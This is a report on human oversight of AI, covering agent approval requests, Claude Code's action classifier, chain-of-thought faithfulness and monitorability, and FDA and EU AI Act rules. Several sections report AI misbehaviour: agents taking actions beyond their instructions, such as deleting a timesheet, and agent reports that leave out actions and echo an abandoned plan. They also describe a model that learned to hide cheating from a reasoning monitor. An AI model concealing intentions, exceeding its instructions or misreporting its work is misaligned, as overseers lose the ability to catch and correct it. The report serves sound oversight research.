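Withholding the answer may have a larger benefit later, when the person has to work without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Participants answered three questions that depended on the same fact. They had help from a simulated AI only with the second, so the third measured what they had learned.

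In the first experiment, the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, participants chose a meal before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. In the third, they saw only an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out the answer themselves. The avocado statement is closer to evidence than to an account of the AI's reasoning.

The table shows the average improvement over the first question, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The last column compares this with questions on which the same people had no AI and learned only whether they were right.

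| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own choice, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than no AI. The result held when the researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants. They also cite a similar finding that people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as those who also saw arrows showing where to turn, and learned more about the route.

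In the second experiment, holding back the AI's answer until people had made their own choice did not produce learning, perhaps because they then accepted or rejected the answer without studying the reason. This approach may still prevent over-reliance, and some of the pilots in the diversion study wanted software to hold back its recommendation in the same way.

The simulated AI was always right, so people who saw only an explanation never saw a false one. The decisions were trivial, and the test of learning came minutes later. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the explanations than people who don't, so the design may help some operators much more than others.

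### Programmers who could see all the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a more demanding skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and diagnosing faults in code. The programmers without AI had practised it more, since they encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says people will still need the skills to catch errors as coding becomes more automated.

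Nothing was hidden from these programmers, since the AI's code was on the screen and they could run it. What they learned seems to have depended on what they did with it. The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and identified six patterns of use:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
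| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. But copying code by hand was no better for learning than pasting it, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than time spent on it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which need less human participation.

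### Newer trials of unaided performance

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss after about 15 minutes. In its second experiment, which analysed 585 people, half had access to GPT-5 while they practised fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019). An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, but its rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated the difference.

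Most of the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. All the groups had done about equally well before the practice began, but the AI users again chose how to use it, so their choice of use may not explain the difference.

A school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) comes closer to showing that the assistant's design itself matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in this trial, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved high-school students' performance on mathematics practice by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A second version of the assistant, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted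 Verification* (2026).

Ordinary assistants can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI used it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. That 9% submitted better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

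Incentives may explain part of the disagreement between these trials. The undergraduates knew they had to learn the topic and that their pay depended on their performance. The people solving fractions were paid the same whatever they answered, and the programmers were told to finish as fast as possible. The tests also measured different skills, such as remembering how carbon capture works and finding a fault in code. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

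*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested two ways to encourage people to do more of the work themselves. Access to an assistant did not by itself significantly change their later unaided performance. Metacognitive feedback, which directs people's attention to their own thinking and learning, led them to delegate fewer answers to the assistant and improved their unaided performance. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on delegation or unaided performance.

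Few trials have measured how well people check claims without help, which is the skill that oversight most depends on. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one that followed people over several weeks. They checked claims better while the AI was helping, but their accuracy before each session's help did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. An organisation that relies on staff to catch an assistant's errors should therefore regularly test those staff on claims they must check alone.

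## AI agents that ask a person to approve their actions

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug and leave it to work for an hour. Many agents pause before a risky step and ask for permission. Once the operator presses "allow", the agent carries out the action itself, unlike a collision warning system that leaves the pilot to fly the manoeuvre.

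### What an approval request can show

Suppose staff at an online shop created test accounts to try out the website, and a developer tells an agent to remove them from the customer database. The agent later asks for permission to delete some records. The table lists the layers of evidence the developer might see, each with an invented example of a mistake it could reveal.

| Layer | What it shows | Error it could reveal |
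|---|---|---|
| Requested action | A delete command that names the live database | The agent should be working on a practice copy |
| Summary of reasons | "Removing inactive accounts, as requested" | The agent has misread the task |
| Written reasoning | No account has a "test" label, so those without orders are probably tests | The agent is guessing |
| Changed files | A nightly clean-up script now contains the same command | The deletion will happen again every night |
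| Test results | A trial run matches 4,200 records, but staff created about 50 test accounts | The command would delete real customers |
| Full log | The backup failed an hour ago | Nobody can undo the deletion |

The request is a directive, the summary and the written reasoning are explanations, and the last three layers are evidence. The changed files can't show the deletion, because the records are in a database, not the code. The log may contain most of the other evidence, but a developer could easily miss one failed backup among hundreds of lines.

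### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted, or perhaps simply because they want to adjust it.

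Anthropic also tested people's attention by replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through each session of a coding study. Only 143 of the 1,053 hired testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

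Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Like the paramedics who read ECGs, the testers did worse on the cases that the software got wrong.

Developers might check commands more carefully than the testers did, because the testers had none of their own code to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. Still, a low catch rate means that people spend a lot of time on review for each dangerous command they stop. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of those, they must review about 7,400 requests to stop one. At five seconds per request, that takes about ten hours.

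In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The user no longer sees a request for each action, though Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An instruction such as "Remove the test accounts" could lead to the same mistake.

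### New and experienced users

New users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's news report on Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share rises above 40%, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

Experienced users seem to switch from approving actions in advance to intervening while the agent works. Interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean paying closer attention, because someone who approves each step can refuse it without interrupting. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit their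 preferences. An interruption can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it usually comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

### Developers who check the code but not the action

Independent surveys suggest that developers pay more attention to an agent's code than to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

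Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, and all these figures are self-reported.

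For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information, and a third had become less careful about permission requests over time.

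People do take more care over actions they recognise as dangerous. About three-quarters of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 69.2% were less likely to permit a deletion than other actions. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo the action. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that a request should state whether and how the user can reverse the action. For the shop's developer, "no backup available" beside the delete button would be more useful than a mention of the failed backup somewhere in a log.

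### Testing what to show before approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much additional evidence helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

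Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant log entries and stated what they showed together, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows.

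| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Neither version worked well when the violation depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

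The override condition can be roughly applied to these figures. Compared with the short description, the fourth display led people to refuse 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests and 6 more of every 100 safe ones. If one request in 100 is unsafe, and ignoring the extra 17 seconds, the fourth display is worthwhile when approving an unsafe request is more than about 19 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Deleting thousands of customer records is easily that bad, but many routine file edits aren't. This calculation probably overstates the display's benefit, because people tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

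A statement of an action's consequence is itself a verdict and may be wrong. The statements in this experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would generate them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a false or incomplete statement.

People may approve an action that goes beyond an agent's task even when the action is clearly described. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven, and 12 of 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since most people were happy for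 the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules did little to spare them from judging individual requests. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about, and let more out-of-scope actions through overall.

### What an agent's own report leaves out

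After finishing a task, an agent usually writes a report of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. When another AI model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

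A good report should leave out most routine steps, so these omissions are not necessarily faults. But the reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user can't treat a fuller report as a sign of better work. The further the agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. A developer who had approved the plan might therefore read a familiar account and miss the change.

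The study cannot show how often the reports were false. The researchers used an AI model to check whether the log supported each claim, but the model agreed with a human coder on only 55 of 99 claims, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than a log

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text can influence what the model does next, but like any explanation it may be incomplete or inaccurate. The software that runs the agent's commands, by contrast, records a log automatically. If the model writes that the backup succeeded but the log shows an error, the developer should believe the log.

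Tests and logs have limits too. A test result comes from running the code, but an agent that misunderstood the task may have written the test with the same misunderstanding. A log shows what happened but not whether the user wanted it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's reasoning reveals what drove its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and reasoning may be more informative on tasks that a model can't do without it. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes research from 2023 in which reasoning matched answers better on harder tasks.

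Written reasoning can still provide useful warnings. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it an imperfect but promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, and warn that it may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

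The developer should therefore act on alarming reasoning but verify reassuring reasoning. If the agent writes that it is guessing which accounts are test accounts, the developer has good reason to refuse the deletion. If it writes that it has checked every account, the developer should look for the check in the log.

Anthropic uses a classifier to review an agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the company feared that a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the commands, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's instructions. The test involved an AI reviewer, so it doesn't establish that people would also do better without explanations.

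### Why developers summarise or hide reasoning

When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Raw reasoning can be long, repetitive and full of abandoned ideas, so a summary is easier to read. Hiding the original also makes the model harder to copy, because a competitor could train its own model on the raw reasoning.

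If customers can read a model's reasoning, its developer has a commercial motive to train the model to make that reasoning polite and reassuring, which could make it less informative to anyone monitoring the model. In an experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and it learned to conceal its intentions while continuing to cheat. A developer that keeps the reasoning private has less motive to improve its appearance and can still monitor the original. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor reasoning and consider this when they develop and release models.

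Anthropic and Google also began to summarise reasoning in 2025, though Anthropic did so only for long passages at first. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions mostly from Claude Code, and only 11.5% contained a separate record of the model's thinking. The thinking passages had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that they were summaries. Coding agents can still show their commands and file changes, which are better evidence of what they did.

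When an agent shows only a summary of its reasoning, users lose some chances to catch a mistake before it acts. The summary may omit the one doubtful assumption in a long passage, and users can't compare it with the original. Outside researchers also have to rely more on the AI developer's monitoring. The loss is smaller for people who would have skipped the reasoning anyway. For example, a shop's developer might never see the agent's guess that accounts without orders were tests, but the number of records beside the delete button would expose the same mistake.

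## Laws that require a person to be able to check the machine

Developers of AI agents can mostly decide how much evidence to show. Companies that sell medical software in the United States have a legal reason to show more, because some of their products are exempt from regulation if a clinician can check the basis for the advice. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk.

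### The US rule on clinical decision software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains the rule in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software escapes only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
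2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out AEDs, ECG software and polyp detectors, however much they show, because they all analyse signals or images.

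To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing the intended users and patients, the software's inputs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Companies may meet the criterion in other ways, but they cannot avoid it by claiming that their software is proprietary.

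The rule lets a company hide the basis for its recommendations if it accepts regulation as a device. The law therefore relies on the clinician to check each recommendation or on the FDA to oversee the product.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

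The FDA still considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives a single specific recommendation. But the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. A program could, for example, recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency could withdraw this leniency.

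The change makes sense because a person needs evidence, not just a list of options, to check a recommendation. A doctor can more easily check one drug name shown with the test results that led to it than three names shown without reasons.

For urgent decisions, the FDA mainly changed its reasoning. It used to exclude time-critical software under the third criterion, an approach that critics said had no basis in the statute. It now excludes such software mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry probably has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore remains a device even if it displays every test result behind the alarm. This fits the override condition, because when checking takes too long, safety depends mostly on how often the machine is right, which a regulator can examine in advance.

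The FDA still gives no clear cut-off for what counts as "time-critical". It will tolerate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from routine measurements, but not software that predicts such problems within the next 24 hours.

The new guidance also asks companies to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure requirements but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

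The guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation. Covington notes that the guidance does not settle how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices over the coming year.

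### Two invented products

Imagine two programs, Open and Closed, that help family doctors choose a drug for type 2 diabetes in non-emergency care. Both read the patient's diagnosis, age and laboratory results from the medical record and list three drugs in order of preference.

Open shows the guideline it follows. Beside each drug, it shows the results that determined the ranking, with their dates, and marks any missing results. A linked page describes the method and the company's tests, including the patients and the results. Closed shows only a "match score" for each drug and a statement that it learned from 200,000 patient records.

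| Criterion | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it: uses single test results | Meets it: uses single test results |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it: ranked options | Meets it: ranked options |
| 4. Basis open to review | Meets it | Fails |
| Status | Not a device | Device |

Suppose the patient's last kidney test is three years old, and the kidneys have since become too weak for the first drug on the list. Open's user can see the date of the test and order a new one, but Closed's user sees a match score of 94% without the date.

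Closed's large training set does not help it pass. In one of the FDA's own examples, software trained on 100,000 cases fails because the clinician can't tell which information it used or what most influenced its recommendations. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, identifies its inputs but still fails because it does not provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or show which of them best match the patient.

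Even with an equally informative screen, Open would also count as a device if it analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor or advised on a sudden, dangerous drop in blood sugar.

The fourth criterion concerns what the company intends the software to enable and sets no minimum number of errors that clinicians must catch. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. Without such a test, nobody would know whether Open's users look at the dates.

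### What the EU AI Act requires

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as some AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must give deployers instructions that cover:

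- the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks
- its performance for particular groups and the data it needs, when appropriate
- its ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, where applicable
- the arrangements for human oversight.

*Article 14*, from the same European Commission text, covers the overseers themselves. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

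- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

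These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. One aim of the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the standards and guidelines they need before the rules take effect.

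### General information or evidence about the case

Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require a system to show the evidence behind each output. Most of the information they require describes the system in general. The passages that come closest to addressing individual cases concern explaining and interpreting outputs, and most include a qualification such as "where applicable".

Suppose hiring software shows a recruiter only that an applicant scored 38 out of 100. The recruiter knows from the manual how accurate the software is overall and that it can misread unusual careers. The recruiter is allowed to override the score, but cannot tell whether the software has mistaken this applicant's parental leave for unemployment.

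This design probably doesn't comply with Article 14, which requires a design that people can oversee effectively, because nobody could oversee this one effectively without seeing the application. But Article 14 only implies that the overseer must see the application, so the provider could argue that the design complies, and regulators or courts may not adopt the stricter reading.

Article 86 of the Act does concern individual cases. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. That may help a rejected applicant complain, but the explanation comes after the decision, too late to help the recruiter make it.

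The US criterion is more specific about what the software must display, but it matters only to companies that want to avoid device regulation. The EU rules will be mandatory for every high-risk system but largely leave open what the system must display.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to show that the bias has decreased. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias also depends on working conditions that the deployer controls. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

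A warning alone may do little good. In the signal detection terms that Langer and colleagues apply to oversight, it mainly makes overseers readier to object, not better at telling correct outputs from errors. For example, a warning might move an overseer from catching 84% of errors and rejecting 16% of correct outputs to catching 98% and rejecting 50%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, then over 1,000 cases the overseer catches 7 more errors and overturns 323 more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs, the overseer needs better evidence or better training in reading it.

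The table compares both laws with the conditions for meaningful oversight.

| Condition | US exemption | EU Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the case | Recommended | Implied at most |
| Information about accuracy | Recommended | Required |
| Skill | Assumes a trained professional | Overseers must be able to understand the system |
| Time | Excludes urgent decisions | Not mentioned |
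| Authority to override | Assumes the professional decides | Required |
| Proof that overseers catch errors | Not required | Not expressly required |

Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence.

### How a human reviewer can legitimise a bad system

A law that requires human review without proof that the review works can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can correct algorithms, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The policies also make faulty algorithms acceptable, because having a reviewer reassures the public and gives managers someone else to blame.

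Green gives the example of a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, judges' discretion has not removed the concern about errors and bias. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has increased detention.

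Green's first criticism is too strong for some of the cases in this report. The paramedics who read ECGs rejected 71% of the machine's wrong messages, and Green cites child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of Green's evidence against transparency concerns explanations or views of a model's workings, not evidence about the case. The second criticism holds even where reviewers are fairly good, because managers can still point to the reviewers instead of fixing the system.

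### Testing whether review works

The usual reply to Green is that organisations can design human review and test whether it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to test it. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. This is easy, but an ineffective overseer could pass. Alternatively, the auditor could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Researchers could use the same method to compare different displays.

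Such tests need specialists, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. An organisation might have to repeat the tests whenever the software or staff change. Some errors are also hard to score because people disagree about what counts as a fair decision. The three researchers suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

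A test of how well people catch the machine's errors need not be impractically large. Suppose a bank plants 20 errors among past loan applications and its staff catch 12. The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50–70%. The bank could randomly show some staff only the software's recommendation and others the applicant's documents as well. It would have to allow for people catching fewer errors when errors are rare.

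Testing addresses Green's first criticism only in organisations that do it. Green proposes a similar requirement for government agencies, which would have to publish evidence that their planned oversight works and win public approval before adopting an algorithm. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be usable, Green would have the agency improve or drop it.

### Whether operators can fairly be blamed

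It is unfair to blame people for missing an error they could not have found. A bystander who presses the shock button on an AED's instruction cannot see the ECG trace and has not been trained to read one. If the advice was wrong, the manufacturer that chose to hide the trace is mainly responsible, along with anyone who failed to maintain the device. Hiding the evidence is reasonable where it saves lives, provided that those who hide it take responsibility for the machine's instructions.

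A person who follows a machine that hides its evidence can still be to blame. A bystander who shocks somebody who is awake and talking has ignored obvious evidence. A family doctor who follows Closed has time to open the patient's record and see the date of the kidney test, so the doctor shares the blame with the company. A person can also be to blame for refusing to obey. A pilot who ignores a TCAS order to climb because it comes without a reason endangers two aircraft.

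Showing the evidence moves some responsibility to the operator, which gives organisations a bad reason to show it. An employer could attach the full application to every score, give the recruiter 20 seconds to review each one, and blame the recruiter for any mistakes. Green describes a similar tactic at Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

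Articles 13 and 14 do not settle when an overseer is liable. A fair standard would be what competent people catch with the same screen and time. In Anthropic's study, only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. If a company's own tests gave a similar figure, the company could hardly call an employee negligent for pressing "allow".

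## How much to show novices and experts

AED makers hide the heart trace from bystanders and often display it on devices for trained crews. The general idea is that an interface should show more evidence as the operator's expertise rises, because experts should catch more of the machine's errors and wrongly override it less often. Experiments only partly support this, because more experienced people are not always better at spotting a machine's mistakes.

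### The expertise reversal effect

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed evidence that teaching methods that work well for beginners can lose their benefit, or even do harm, with more experienced learners. A beginner in algebra often learns more from a worked example, which sets out every step of a solution, than from trying to solve the problem alone. But a student who already knows the method has to read steps they don't need and reconcile them with their own.

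The expertise reversal effect is a reason to give experts less guidance, but not to hide evidence from novices. A worked example shows the problem and the reasoning as well as the answer, while a directive-only design gives just the answer. The research also concerns learning, whereas a bystander with an AED has to act correctly once. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, not professional standing.

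### Knowing the task and knowing the machine

An operator can know a task well without knowing how the machine fails at it. A waterworks engineer may be an expert at reading vibration curves but not know that a new sensor reads too high in frost. A trainee who has seen the sensor do this will doubt a warning on a cold morning, even if they can't read the curve.

Operators can often learn how a machine fails much faster than they can learn to read its evidence. Learning to read heart traces takes long practice, but a nurse could learn in a few minutes that an AED sometimes counts a tall T wave as an extra heartbeat. The nurse would still need to see the trace to use that knowledge. Operators also need to know how often the machine is wrong.

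### Experienced people with right and wrong advice

By 2023, medical experiments had found that less experienced people gain the most from good advice. When Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested AI support for diagnosing skin lesions, the least experienced clinicians improved most, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including specialists. Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct advice about X-rays, and non-radiologists benefited considerably when the advice came with marks on the image. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not test whether the marks help physicians reject mistakes.

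Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested both kinds of advice on 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Everyone took a short lesson on praising students effectively, then judged whether tutors' messages did this. In some rounds a GPT-4 model labelled each message as effective or not, and in others it also gave written reasons. The researchers set its accuracy at 80%. The table shows how often participants judged the messages correctly.

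| Participants | AI output shown | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 74.9% | 48.4% |
| Tutors | Label | 79.4% | 34.0% |
| Tutors | Label and reasons | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| Others | None | 77.7% | 46.4% |
| Others | Label | 86.6% | 24.5% |
| Others | Label and reasons | 88.5% | 20.3% |

When shown only the label, tutors rejected significantly more wrong labels than the others did, and also significantly more right ones. In signal detection terms, the average rates imply a discriminability of about 0.4 in both groups, so neither was better at telling right labels from wrong ones. This suggests that the tutors were only more willing to object, rather than using their expertise. Without AI, the tutors were also no more accurate than the others.

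Under the override condition with equal losses, tutors would have done better to accept every label once the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. For the other participants, the threshold was about 65%. The written reasons led people to accept more labels, both right and wrong. The reasons did not significantly change overall accuracy, and they added four or five seconds per message.

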